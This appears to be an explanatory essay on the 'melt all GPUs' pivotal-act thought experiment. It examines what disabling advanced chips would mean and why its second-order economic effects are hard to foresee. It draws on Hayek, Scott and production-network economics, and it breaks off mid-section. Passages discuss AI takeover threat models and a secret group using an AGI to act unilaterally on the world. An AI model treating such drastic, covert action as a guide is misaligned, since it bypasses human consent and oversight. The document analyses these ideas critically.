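# Second-Order Effects of Disabling the World's Computing Hardware

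## What it would mean to disable the world's advanced chips

Disabling the world's advanced computer chips is a thought experiment from the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect that somebody will eventually build an AI that destroys humanity, and they have asked what single event could rule this out. Their usual example is the loss of the hardware on which AI runs. Critics answer that medicine, finance, infrastructure and supply chains depend on the same hardware in ways that no planner can list. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone could predict what would happen if these chips stopped working. That depends on which chips stop and whether anyone can switch them on again.

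### Kinds of chip

The OECD's *Chips, nodes and wafers* (2024) sorts chips into four broad groups: logic chips, which calculate; memory chips, which store data; analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as a voltage or a sound; and all other chips.

AI depends above all on logic chips, which come in several kinds. A central processing unit (CPU) works through instructions largely in sequence and can do almost any job, from running a phone's operating system to keeping a bank's accounts. An accelerator gives up some of that versatility to do many calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images, are the best-known kind of accelerator, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. *AI Chips* (2020), from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, explains that AI algorithms consist largely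 of identical, independent calculations, so a suitable chip can do many at once. Such a chip can also use less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip), and fetch data from memory faster. CSET put the resulting advantage over CPUs at tens to thousands of times.

Far simpler chips do much everyday work. A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip that runs a single device, such as a thermostat or the motor of a car window. Power chips regulate the flow of electricity. These simpler chips and advanced chips come from different manufacturing processes. Engineers name each generation of process by a length in nanometres (nm), though for recent generations the number is closer to a brand name than a measurement. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape* (2025), factories use the newest processes, below 6 nm, for AI accelerators, the main chips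 of the latest phones, and fast processors in servers and personal computers. Microcontrollers typically come from processes between 22 and 90 nm, and power-management and analog chips come from processes of 90 nm and above. The OECD sets the boundary between advanced and mature logic chips at 20 nm.

An advanced chip is not necessarily used for AI. The same kind of factory can make processors for phones and accelerators for data centres.

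### Where the idea comes from

The example comes from a written discussion on 5 September 2021 between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI set up the discussion, which was about how hard it would be to align advanced AI, that is, to make it reliably do what people want.

Yudkowsky argued that someone will eventually be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, and then scale it to dangerous levels. In the best case, he thought, only a very few groups would have it for the first three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would scale it up until it destroyed the world. For humanity to survive, one of the first groups would have to use its AGI to prevent this. Writers in the field use the term "pivotal act"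 for a single action large enough to end the period in which someone could build an AI that destroys humanity. Yudkowsky said such an act has to "flip the gameboard", and his example of one on that scale was "melt all GPUs".

In the same message he said that this was not the act he had in mind. It would have to work across the whole open world, with all its complicated details, so aligning an AI to do it would be harder than it needed to be, and "we should do some other thing instead". The example conveyed how much power a pivotal act takes. It also conveyed how far any such act lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as fit for discussion. To a listener who took offence he could reply: "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." (His real candidate, which he did not name, lay outside the window too, so the reply reassures less than it first seems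 to. At least one reader on the forum where the transcript circulated complained of exactly this.)

Yudkowsky returned to the example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. There the verb is "burn", and he described burning all GPUs more exactly, as a "mild overestimate" of the power someone would need to stop others from destroying the world. The overestimate matters because, he wrote, if burning the GPUs were the smallest act that would work, it would also be the correct one, and he could not then disown it. He also used the example to test other people's proposals, by asking how each method could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. With many methods, the system is either too weak to do this or not easy to align. He did not think voluntary restraint by the large actors would be enough, because ever weaker actors would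 later become able to build AGI.

In later forum comments he called the melting of all GPUs unrealistic as a pivotal act, again because of the alignment problem it would pose. He did suppose, for the sake of argument, a system that could do it without damaging people or vital infrastructure. That condition covers damage done along the way. It does not cover infrastructure that needs the missing chips in order to run, and neither the 2021 message nor the 2022 passage takes that up. Both are about power and alignment, and it would be a mistake to read either as a plan whose author had weighed the side effects. (Critics also attack the aim itself: Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal Act Intentions*, argues that a team which plans for such an act will grow distrustful and rash.)

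### Four different losses

After the example spread beyond its original setting, people began to argue about its consequences. The phrase "all GPUs" is too vague for that argument because people use similar names for at least four different events.

The narrowest case is the loss of AI accelerators while every other chip keeps working. Training of new large AI models stops that day, and so do the chatbots, coding assistants and image generators that companies run in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the data-centre GPUs sold by Nvidia and AMD, together with the in-house designs of Google, Amazon and Huawei, make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the accumulated world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a common unit based on Nvidia's H100 GPU.

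Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only about a quarter of the world total. Google and Meta own about another third, which they divide between their AI laboratories, cloud services and other internal uses. So even if only advanced chips were disabled, the world would lose much besides frontier AI. Payments, email, telephone calls and patient records would keep working, since ordinary processors can handle them, except where a step relies on an AI model.

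Phone makers and many laptop makers put a GPU on the same piece of silicon as the CPU, and CSET's definition of an AI chip includes these GPUs. "All GPUs", taken literally, would therefore include most people's phones. A narrower version from the forum discussions would not include phones, because it covers only large clusters of GPUs and bars new systems that link more than one GPU.

Losing all advanced chips would be a much larger event. Modern phones, laptops and servers would stop on the first day, along with everything that passes through a data centre, whether or not it involves AI. Machines that contain only simple chips would still work, as would computers with processors from before the dividing line. A pump with its own microcontroller would keep pumping, though the operator's monitoring screen might be dark. Memory makes the boundary harder to draw. According to the OECD, most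 memory chips now produced are made with processes between 6 and 22 nm, so a definition based on process alone would also remove the working memory that current computers need to run.

Suppose instead that every existing chip survives and only the production of new advanced chips ends. Almost nobody outside the industry would notice on the first day. Phones, servers and accelerators would keep running, but their owners could not replace them as they wore out. Other factories could not easily fill the gap. The OECD's data include 48 plants capable of making advanced logic chips, and 96 per cent of those make nothing else. Commodity memory also comes from a limited number of highly specialised plants, according to the OECD. Five economies (China, Taiwan, Korea, Japan and the United States) hold nearly 90 per cent of the world's capacity for chips of all kinds. Plants for simpler chips are more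 adaptable, and about three quarters of those that make mature logic also make some other type. The OECD warns that its records of what each plant can produce are probably incomplete, so these shares are rough.

An agreed shutdown leaves the hardware intact. Governments or companies switch off a stated set of machines on a stated date, users have notice, and all other machines keep running. The agreement may also leave the chips running and restrict only their use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI, would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and leave runs below $10^{22}$ unrestricted. If a hospital system turns out to need a machine on the list, its owner can turn the machine back on, although patients may be harmed before that happens.

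### The objection from ordinary processors

The loss of accelerators alone looks like the version with the mildest side effects, but readers in the forum discussions doubted that it could stay that narrow. One said that each further loss of computers would slow AI development more, until it stopped indefinitely when none were left, but would also disrupt the economy more, because people use computers to run supply chains and do much else. Losing only GPUs seems to slow AI a great deal with relatively little other disruption. But the same reader pointed out that CPUs can do much of the same work, and that chip designers would respond with new designs that fell outside whatever definition of a GPU was in force. A lasting slowdown might therefore require disabling many more kinds of chip. Another participant thought that a world with almost no computers would probably lead to billions of deaths,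 but gave no calculation.

The strength of the objection depends on what the CPUs are needed for. Running a trained model, known as inference, is easier than training one, and evidence that CPUs can do it has grown. In 2020 CSET judged CPUs suitable only for some simpler AI tasks and "less and less useful as AI advances". *Memory Access Characterization of Large Language Models in CPU Environment* (2025) cites GPUs as only four to five times faster than CPUs for language models, with little difference for small ones. *SMEPilot* (2026) reports that its software, running on CPUs with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic, the main operation in AI, achieved 72 to 96 per cent of the performance of the GPU it was compared with.

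A CPU can sometimes run a model that is too large for the same computer's GPU, because it can use more memory. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026), a study of language models for clinical use, ran Gemma-2-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on the CPU of a consumer desktop without using its GPU. The compressed model takes up 16.65 gigabytes, which is too much for the GPU's 6 gigabytes of memory but fits in the desktop's main memory of about 67 gigabytes.

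None of this work involves training large new models, which are the main concern of the pivotal-act argument. For training, CSET's older estimate that accelerators are tens to thousands of times faster than CPUs is the better guide. A training run that takes three months on accelerators would take two and a half years on the same number of CPUs if the factor is ten, and 250 years if it is a thousand. An organisation with a very large stock of servers might accept two and a half years, but nobody would start a run that took 250.

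The objection is therefore right about existing models, which anyone with a copy could keep using, though more slowly. It is weaker against the claim that losing accelerators would delay the next generation of models. But Yudkowsky asked for an act that prevents the disaster, and he did not consider a delay enough. Anyone who accepts that standard also has to worry about slow training on many CPUs and about new kinds of chips, so they move from disabling only accelerators towards disabling all advanced chips, which increases the side effects.

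### First-order and second-order effects

A first-order effect is the direct result of losing the hardware, such as a service that stops. A second-order effect results from first-order effects and may appear in a place that has no advanced chips.

Suppose hospital laboratories in a region send their test results to a public-health office through a shared reporting system. The servers fail, and the first-order effect is that the reports stop. During the same week, nine people in four towns fall ill from one contaminated batch of cheese. Each hospital treats its own two or three patients correctly, but nobody sees the nine results together, so the cheese stays in the shops and another sixty people eat it and fall ill. Their illness is a second-order effect of the server failure, even though neither the cheese nor the shops had anything to do with computing.

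Someone with a good register of servers could have predicted that the reports would stop. To predict the sixty cases, they would also have needed to know whether laboratory staff still phone unusual results to the office, whether anyone there has time to compare them, and whether a bad batch would reach the shops that week. Somebody knows the first two, though perhaps nobody has written them down, but the third is a matter of chance.

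The chain also differs across the four events. If only accelerators fail, the reporting system very likely keeps working. If all advanced chips fail, it stops at once, and the telephones that might have replaced it may well stop too. If only production ends, the reporting system lasts until a server breaks and the hospital can't find a replacement, perhaps years later and at different times in different towns. If the shutdown is agreed, the office can ask beforehand to keep its servers, if someone there has realised what they are for.

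## Why a planner may lack the needed knowledge

The sixty cases of food poisoning would have been hard to predict partly because laboratory staff had never written down what they did with an unusual result. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) based an argument against central planning on this kind of knowledge. He was taking part in a dispute about whether a government could run an economy sensibly without market prices. He reasoned roughly as follows.

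1. If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic.
2. No single mind ever knows all this. Many people each hold a piece, and the pieces are incomplete and often contradict one another.
3. A panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine, a colleague's unused skill, or a surplus stock that somebody could draw on when supplies stop.
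4. Statistics cannot carry this knowledge to a central office. To produce them, someone has to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may turn on exactly that difference.
5. Circumstances also change from day to day. Goods keep arriving because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver.
6. The "man on the spot" should therefore make the decision. From the rest of the economy he needs only some sign of what has become scarcer, and prices give him that.

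Of Hayek's examples of local knowledge, surplus stock is the most relevant to chips. A hospital storeman may know that two retired servers are still in the basement, or that one ward kept its paper charts. A planner who doesn't know this will overestimate the harm, while one who assumes the charts are still there, when they went to a recycler last spring, will underestimate it. Hayek's argument therefore gives a reason to distrust forecasts of the harm, but no reason to think they are too low rather than too high.

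### Why people fail to foresee consequences

Nine years earlier, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton had asked the broader question of why deliberate acts of any kind lead to results that the actor did not expect. He found five causes.

Ignorance is the most obvious reason a planner may fail to foresee consequences. Merton included under it both pure chance and the limits on how much people can learn before they have to act. Error often comes from habit, when someone assumes that what worked before will work again. A planner would make this mistake by concluding that hospitals could get through a year without computers because they can get through an afternoon. Sometimes a person wants the intended result so much that he never considers other effects. Basic values can have a similar effect, because someone who believes that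 duty demands an act may treat its consequences as irrelevant. Finally, a public prediction can turn out wrong because people act on it. If an institute announced that pharmacies would run out of insulin six weeks after a shutdown, pharmacies might stock up, and their supplies would last longer.

A group that expected everyone on Earth to die unless it acted would be especially likely to consider only the intended result. Almost any side effect seems small beside extinction. That comparison may be correct, but it leaves the group little motive to investigate the side effects carefully. The self-defeating prediction could benefit the public, but only if the group published its forecast.

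Merton also warned against treating "unforeseen" as another word for "bad". Some of what nobody foresees after a disaster is other people's ingenuity.

### The simplified forest

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott (1998) traced the failure of some large state planning schemes partly to what he called high modernism, a faith that experts can redesign society from a simplified picture of it. He used a forest as his model case.

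In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state timber and feared a shortage of wood. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a precise count. He sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one colour for each size of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. A forester could then use the resulting tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest from his office.

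At first foresters simplified only their records, but then they made the forest itself match those records. They cleared the underbrush, hauled away fallen trees and branches, and planted straight rows of trees of the same age, often all Norway spruce. Peasants immediately lost the grazing, food and medicines they had got from the old forest. But the first timber crop did so well over its about eighty years that foresters around the world copied the method.

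The second crop did worse than the first. Scott quotes Richard Plochmann, who wrote on German forestry, as saying that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first spruces had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The dead wood had housed insects, birds and mammals that help to make new soil, so the foresters who cleared it away had removed part of what kept the forest growing. Later foresters put up nesting boxes and had schoolchildren look after transplanted ant colonies, with mixed results.

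Scott thought that plans for people fail in a similar way, because they leave out the local, practical knowledge that people gain from experience. He called this knowledge *mētis*, from a Greek word. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers follow every written rule exactly, and production almost stops because the rules only work when workers supplement them with unwritten habits.

In his view, a full-scale disaster requires four conditions together: a state that has reduced nature and society to simple administrative categories, a high-modernist faith in redesign, an authoritarian government willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist.

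Destroying the world's GPUs would meet Scott's four conditions only in part. "All GPUs" is a simplified category that covers phones as well as training clusters. A group strong enough to act alone could impose its decision on everybody, as an authoritarian state can. Surprise would leave the public as unable to object as war or economic collapse did in Scott's cases. Faith in a better design is missing, because Yudkowsky did not suggest that the world would run better without GPUs. But the four conditions explain disasters of state-led social engineering, and other kinds of acts can also turn out very badly.

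Critics think Scott gave simplification too little credit. Standard seed varieties, synthetic fertiliser and mechanised farming help feed most of the world's eight billion people, and many smallholders would happily trade the yearly risk of bad weather for a salary. Henry Farrell, in *High Modernism made our world*, admires Scott's critique but finds no compelling alternative in it. He adds that hardly anyone, peasants included, wants to return to a society that relies on peasant knowledge. Scott conceded part of this, calling state records vital to welfare and freedom. He also denied that he was arguing in his book for leaving everything to markets, which also standardise when that is profitable.

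Standardisation makes the side effects of disabling chips easier to foresee. If a thousand clinics run the same record system, someone who studies one clinic learns something about all of them. But the standardised systems are also the ones that would stop, and people would have to fall back on local skills, some of which they have let lapse because those systems worked so well.

### Taking one input away

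Someone who designs a collective farm must know how to make a farm work. Someone who takes one input out of an economy begins with an order that already works and means to leave the rest of it alone, which sounds less demanding. To do it safely, though, they would need to know at least:

- where people use the input, and for what;
- what each user would do without it, and for how long;
- whether those substitutes would hold up if everyone needed them at once;
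- what people would do when they saw how others were reacting.

A thorough survey could find most uses of computing hardware and the substitutes people have in mind. It would be less likely to show whether those substitutes would work if everyone needed them at once. Suppose forty clinics each report that they will send test results by courier if the network fails. All forty answers are true, but the district's only courier firm has six vans and takes bookings through a website.

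A planner who designs something new also has advantages over one who removes something already in use. Scott found that Brasília, which planners laid out from nothing, was kept going by a great deal of unplanned activity, as residents filled the gaps in the design. A designer can also start with one village, whereas removing an input everywhere affects every use of it at once, including uses the planner has never heard of.

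In the forest story, the foresters removed the dead wood. Counting every log they hauled away would not have helped, because they did not know what the logs did. Anyone who thinks about removing chips at least knows that chips do a great deal, and would presumably look harder at the consequences. The damage to the forest also took about a century to show clearly, whereas people would notice a dead server within minutes and could start to respond.

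Scott advised taking small steps and preferring those that can be undone. Destroying hardware cannot follow this advice, but an agreed shutdown can, for instance with a week's trial on one class of machine. In a footnote, he allowed that one might waive the rule on reversibility if catastrophe seemed imminent and quick decisions were essential. People who favour a pivotal act believe they are in that situation.

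### Adapting without a planner

If users can adapt without instructions, a planner might not need to know most of this. Hayek's best-known example supports that possibility. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. The price of tin rises, and its users economise without needing to know which happened. The few people who do know of the shortage look for other supplies. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes, to their own substitutes, and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, and hardly any of them know why. Hayek claimed only that they move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly.

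Since one of his two causes is the loss of a supply, the example comes close to the case of chips. It fits best if only the production of new advanced chips ends. The price of servers rises, owners repair machines that they would have scrapped, and an advertising firm with fifty servers sells twenty to a group of hospitals. It fits fairly well if only accelerators fail. The price of time on ordinary processors goes up, and people stop using AI for trivial purposes before they stop using it for valuable ones. Nobody has to list the uses beforehand. (The result is not necessarily humane. A price reflects what buyers can pay, and a public clinic on a fixed budget may lose to the advertising firm.)

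Hayek's tin example does not hold if all advanced chips fail, because people use chips, unlike tin, to learn what is scarce. Hayek described the price system as "a system of telecommunications" and thought this more than a metaphor. A buyer today typically sees a price on a screen, sends an order over a network and pays through a bank's servers. If those stop at the same time as the supply, the hospitals cannot find the firm with spare servers, and the spare servers do not work anyway. One supplier can replace another only if the same event has not stopped both. People could still trade with cash, paper and conversation, but more slowly and with fewer partners.

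Prices also have a limit even when every network is running. Hayek wrote that a decision-maker can rely on them alone "in any small change". A hospital that pays 5,000 dollars for a server shows that one more server is worth at least 5,000 dollars to it, but this tells an observer very little about what the hospital would lose if every server disappeared. Let $V(q)$ be the value that people get from $q$ servers. The price is roughly the slope $V'(q)$, so losing a small number $\Delta$ of servers reduces that value by about $V'(q)\,\Delta$. Losing all of them reduces it by $V(q)-V(0)$, which can be far more than the price times the number of servers, because the slope gets steeper as servers become scarce. How much steeper depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A planner who estimated the harm from today's prices would therefore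 tend to underestimate it.

### Secrecy and consultation

A government planning a shutdown could learn some of what it didn't know by asking. It could survey hospitals and banks, hold drills, publish a draft list of machines, and change the list if a water company objected. A small group acting in secret can do almost none of this, because asking every hospital what would happen if its computers stopped for good would soon raise suspicion. The group can read public registers and company reports, but those serve other purposes, and it can't ask follow-up questions.

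*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) compares two ways of deciding who gets what. In one, everyone simultaneously sends a single message to a central planner, who decides from these messages alone. In the other, people can respond to one another, which for some problems requires exponentially less information.

A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. A supplier knows which one of about a million parts will run out, and a hospital knows which of those parts it can manage without. If they can talk, the supplier names the part, which takes 20 binary digits (because $2^{20}$ is about a million), and the hospital answers yes or no with one more. If they must both write to a planner at the same moment, the hospital doesn't know which part will run out, so it has to send an answer for each of the million parts.

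The mathematical result applies to particular problems, not to economic life as a whole. It does not favour markets alone, since a government can also exchange messages back and forth with people. A secret group, however, is worse off than even a planner who gets one message from each person, because nobody has sent it any.

Consulting owners can produce unreliable information, because once a government offers exemptions, every owner has a reason to exaggerate how much depends on a machine. Consultation also gives people advance notice, and so time to hide hardware. A planner who thinks that notice would defeat the purpose will act in secret, without the information that consultation could have provided.

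### Whether an AI could do the foreseeing

In the pivotal-act scenario, the group has an AGI and might use it to do the forecasting. Economists' older arguments against planning do not rule this out. Part of their case was that nobody could do the calculations, a problem computers have largely solved. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper sympathetic to planning, no longer considers computation an obstacle, but it calls the objection that a planner would not know what to compute "still very valid". *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) notes that Hayek and his predecessor Ludwig von Mises wrote about human policymakers, and it does not try to model a mind without human limits. How well an AI could forecast depends on what kind of facts it needs.

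Some facts are already on record, such as which hospital bought which servers or which bank rents space in which data centre. An AI that could read all the records would know far more of these facts than any ministry does. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) suggests how useful such knowledge is by comparing a computer planner with two simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner uses a matrix $A$, which lists how much of each product it takes to make one unit of every other product. If $d$ is what people finally want, total output $x$ must satisfy $x = Ax + d$, and a computer can solve this as $x = (I-A)^{-1}d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

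The planner did far better than either market, averaging 0.10 on a scale of overall harm where lower is better, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. When the simulation disrupted fuel deliveries, the planner's score for unmet essential needs was 0.08, against 0.78 and 0.67 for the two markets. But Fernández Salguero himself warns that the design favours the planner. The simulation gives the planner the matrix, while the market's firms never use it, and in a typical run about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm. The matrix holds much of the information that Hayek said no central office could collect. Losing chips would also change the matrix, because a clinic that had used a minute of computing per patient would, for example, now need an hour of a clerk's time.

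Other facts are not recorded anywhere, but a clever reader could infer them. For example, a clinic that has ordered no paper forms for six years probably has no paper system to fall back on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case in this area, because it can make local people's knowledge explicit and process much more of it. In the economist Avi Goldfarb's summary of their model (*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*), a headquarters no longer has to leave decisions to people on the spot, because it can obtain what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this. Farrell, however, regards it as an open question whether machine learning can capture tacit knowledge better than the old rule books did.

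Even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, a secret group lacks the access to the world's hospitals that a headquarters has to its own branches. Moving staff's know-how into an AI system may make a firm easier for outsiders to predict, but it also puts that know-how on the hardware the group wants to remove.

The hardest facts for a planner to learn are those that do not exist until people react. In a column on AI and central planning (2023; also in Addis Fortune's *View From Arada*, 2026), Daron Acemoglu reads Hayek as concerned with how people create information when they adapt to change, as much as with how they use it. He concludes that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with this. An old French tax illustrates the difficulty. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes Scott's account of how the state taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows,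 which officials could count quite accurately. According to Scott, peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century.

Reactions to other people's reactions are even harder to predict. Suppose card payments have failed in a town of 100 households. One household rushes to buy up food whatever the others do. A second does so once it has seen one other do it, a third once it has seen two, and so on up to the last, which waits until it has seen 99. Each purchase sets off the next, and the shops are soon empty. But if the second household waits until it has seen two others instead of one, nobody follows the first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this kind of example well known. The average household is almost the same in both cases, so even an excellent survey might not reveal the difference, and the households themselves may not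 know how they would behave.

Acemoglu's conclusion still seems too strong. An AI that could not tell which town it was looking at could still say that both outcomes were possible, and perhaps how likely each was. That is enough for some decisions, such as those where the planner could accept even the worst outcome in the range. But the group would have to trust the range, and it could not test the forecast on a single town without revealing itself. Yudkowsky's worry about aligning an AI that must work across the whole open world also applies here, because a forecast of how billions of people will react covers nearly all of that world.

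## How the loss of one input spreads through an economy

For small losses, a planner may need hardly any local knowledge. Economists have a rule for how much a country's output changes when one industry becomes slightly better or worse at what it does, and the rule requires only sales figures. The economist Charles Hulten derived it in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978). Take the change in the industry's productivity and multiply it by the industry's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use. If an industry with sales worth 4 per cent of GDP becomes 1 per cent less productive, total output falls by about 0.04 per cent. In symbols, with labour and capital held fixed,

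$$d\log Y=\sum_i \lambda_i\, d\log A_i,$$

where $Y$ is total output, $A_i$ is the productivity of industry $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its sales divided by GDP. The shares can add up to more than one, because a steel mill's sales count in full and so do those of the carmaker that buys the steel.

Hulten's theorem looks too simple, since it leaves out how hard a product is to replace. In an essay for EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), the economist David Baqaee explains why such details drop out. In a competitive economy, the price of an input reflects what a little more of it is worth, as with the hospital's server, so spending on it shows how much output depends on it at the margin. Resources are also already in roughly their best uses, and moving a few of them changes total output very little. (If sellers charge well above cost, neither statement holds, and the theorem can fail even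 for small changes.)

Hulten wanted to account for economic growth and assumed that everything changes smoothly, but the loss of the world's accelerators would be large and abrupt.

### Losses too large for the theorem

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity production, each of which has sales of roughly 4 per cent of US GDP. Losing half of the electricity would do more damage than losing half of Walmart, because shoppers can go to other shops but a factory can't run its machines on something else. Hulten's theorem predicts equal damage because the sales are equal, but Baqaee and Farhi showed that it is only a first approximation, which can become very poor as losses get larger. When something hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises by proportionally more than its quantity falls. People then spend a larger share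 of their income on it, whereas Walmart's share would shrink. The share from before the loss therefore understates the importance of an input like electricity.

The elasticity of substitution, $e$, is the percentage by which people change the ratio in which they use two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. At $e=1$, a scarcer input's higher price offsets its lower quantity, so its share of spending stays the same. Below 1, its share rises as it becomes scarcer. At zero, people need the two inputs in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels.

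Suppose an input accounts for 1 per cent of costs ($s=0.01$) and only 10 per cent of it remains ($x=0.1$). If normal output is 1, output after the loss is

$$Y=\left[(1-s)+s\,x^{(e-1)/e}\right]^{e/(e-1)}.$$

This is a two-input version of a case from Baqaee and Farhi in which workers cannot move to make up the shortage. The numbers are invented for illustration.

- At $e=1$ the formula would divide by zero, but as $e$ approaches 1 it approaches $Y=x^s=0.1^{0.01}=0.977$. Output falls by 2.3 per cent. Hulten's theorem gives the same answer, because at $e=1$ it is exact for losses of any size.
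- At $e=0.5$ the inner exponent is $-1$, and $0.1^{-1}=10$. The bracket is $0.99+0.01\times 10=1.09$. The outer exponent is also $-1$, so $Y=1/1.09=0.917$, a fall of 8.3 per cent.
- At $e=0.2$ the inner exponent is $-4$, and $0.1^{-4}=10{,}000$. The bracket is $0.99+100=100.99$. The outer exponent is $-0.25$, so $Y=0.315$, a fall of 68 per cent.
- As $e$ approaches zero, output approaches whatever the scarcest input allows. That is $Y=x=0.1$, a fall of 90 per cent.

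Smaller losses give a very different picture:

| Elasticity | Fall in output, 99% of input left | 50% left | 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 3.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 90% |

When 99 per cent of an input remains, the elasticity of substitution makes almost no difference to output unless it is extremely close to zero. An outage that stops one machine in a hundred is therefore a very poor guide to what would happen if ninety stopped. Small losses can also mislead about which input matters most. In Baqaee and Farhi's model of the US economy, a small setback to construction does more damage than an equally small one to oil and gas, but the order reverses for very large losses.

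The forecast is also sensitive to how much of the input survives. At $e=0.2$, output is predicted to fall by 39 per cent if 20 per cent of the input remains, and by 68 per cent if only 10 per cent does.

Baqaee and Farhi offer a better approximation than Hulten's, which in this example is

$$\log Y\approx s\log x+\tfrac12\, s(1-s)\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)(\log x)^2.$$

At $e=0.2$ it gives a fall of 12 per cent, compared with 68 per cent from the full formula. They recommend solving a model in full wherever that is feasible, and doing so clearly makes a difference for a loss of nine-tenths.

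When none of the input remains ($x=0$), the full formula gives zero output for every elasticity of 1 or less, even if the input makes up only 1 per cent of costs. This can't be right for accelerators, since the world economy ran without them a few decades ago. The formula fails here because it holds the elasticity constant however scarce the input becomes. In reality, people might find the first half of their accelerators easy to give up and the next 40 per cent very hard, then discover that a few old methods still work without any. Nobody can infer this pattern from the accounts of an economy that has plenty of chips.

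Historical data are also of limited use for predicting losses. Baqaee and Farhi applied their method to the oil crises of the 1970s, which they estimate left world oil production about 13 per cent below its trend. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979. The estimated loss is 0.23 per cent of world output using the 1972 share, but 0.61 per cent using the average of the two shares. The second calculation needs the 1979 share, which nobody had in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi point out that a more detailed version of this calculation can likewise explain a loss only after it has happened.

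### The missing number

A planner could roughly estimate spending on accelerators from company accounts, but the elasticity is much harder to find. Baqaee and Farhi used three broad values for the whole US economy because estimates of more detailed ones "are not available": 0.9 for how easily consumers switch between the products of different industries, 0.5 for how easily firms replace bought-in inputs with their own labour and capital, and 0.001 for how easily firms replace one bought-in input with another.

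There seems to be no published estimate of how much the economy depends on accelerators. The closest is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing power with the work of researchers. If the input is defined as research computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that replacement is easy. If it is defined as the number of experiments at the scale of the leading models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so replacement would be close to impossible. In the worked example, output would fall by 1.2 per cent with an elasticity of 2.58 and by 90 per cent with an elasticity of zero. The result therefore depends on how the input is defined, even for AI research, the one use that economists have studied.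 The estimates can't be applied to other users, such as hospitals or banks.

Older estimates for machinery in general don't fill the gap. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labour in the United States but cautions that this range does not apply specifically to AI.

There may be no single number for how easily an economy can replace a lost input. During the COVID-19 pandemic, analysts at IHS Markit, a business-information firm, rated how badly each industry needed each of its inputs to keep producing in a lockdown. According to *In and out of lockdown* (2021), they rated 477 combinations of industry and input as critical and 2,338 as non-critical, and gave others a middle rating. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020) put these ratings into a model of the British economy. Output fell most when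 the model treated every input as irreplaceable, and less when it used the analysts' ratings. The ratings cover whole industries, however, so a hospital's appointment software and its software for reading scans would probably share one rating, even though a clerk could take over the appointments but might not be able to help with the scans.

The elasticity also depends on how many suppliers fail at once. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry tend to replace one another easily, while whole industries do not. If one cloud company lost its accelerators, many customers could move to a competitor, and an economist who studied the episode would find a high elasticity. That estimate would greatly overstate how easily customers could find substitutes if every accelerator were lost.

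The effect of losing an input also changes from week to week. An insurer that sorts claims with an AI model may have no replacement for it on the first morning, a backlog of several thousand claims by the end of the week, and twenty temporary clerks sorting claims a month later.

### Cascades and common-mode failures

The formula treats the economy as a single recipe and leaves out the order in which things stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes two ways many services can fail. In a common-mode failure, they stop under the same conditions because they share a weakness. In a cascade, one service stops because another did. The paper is about harm that AI might cause, but the distinction applies just as well to the loss of computing hardware.

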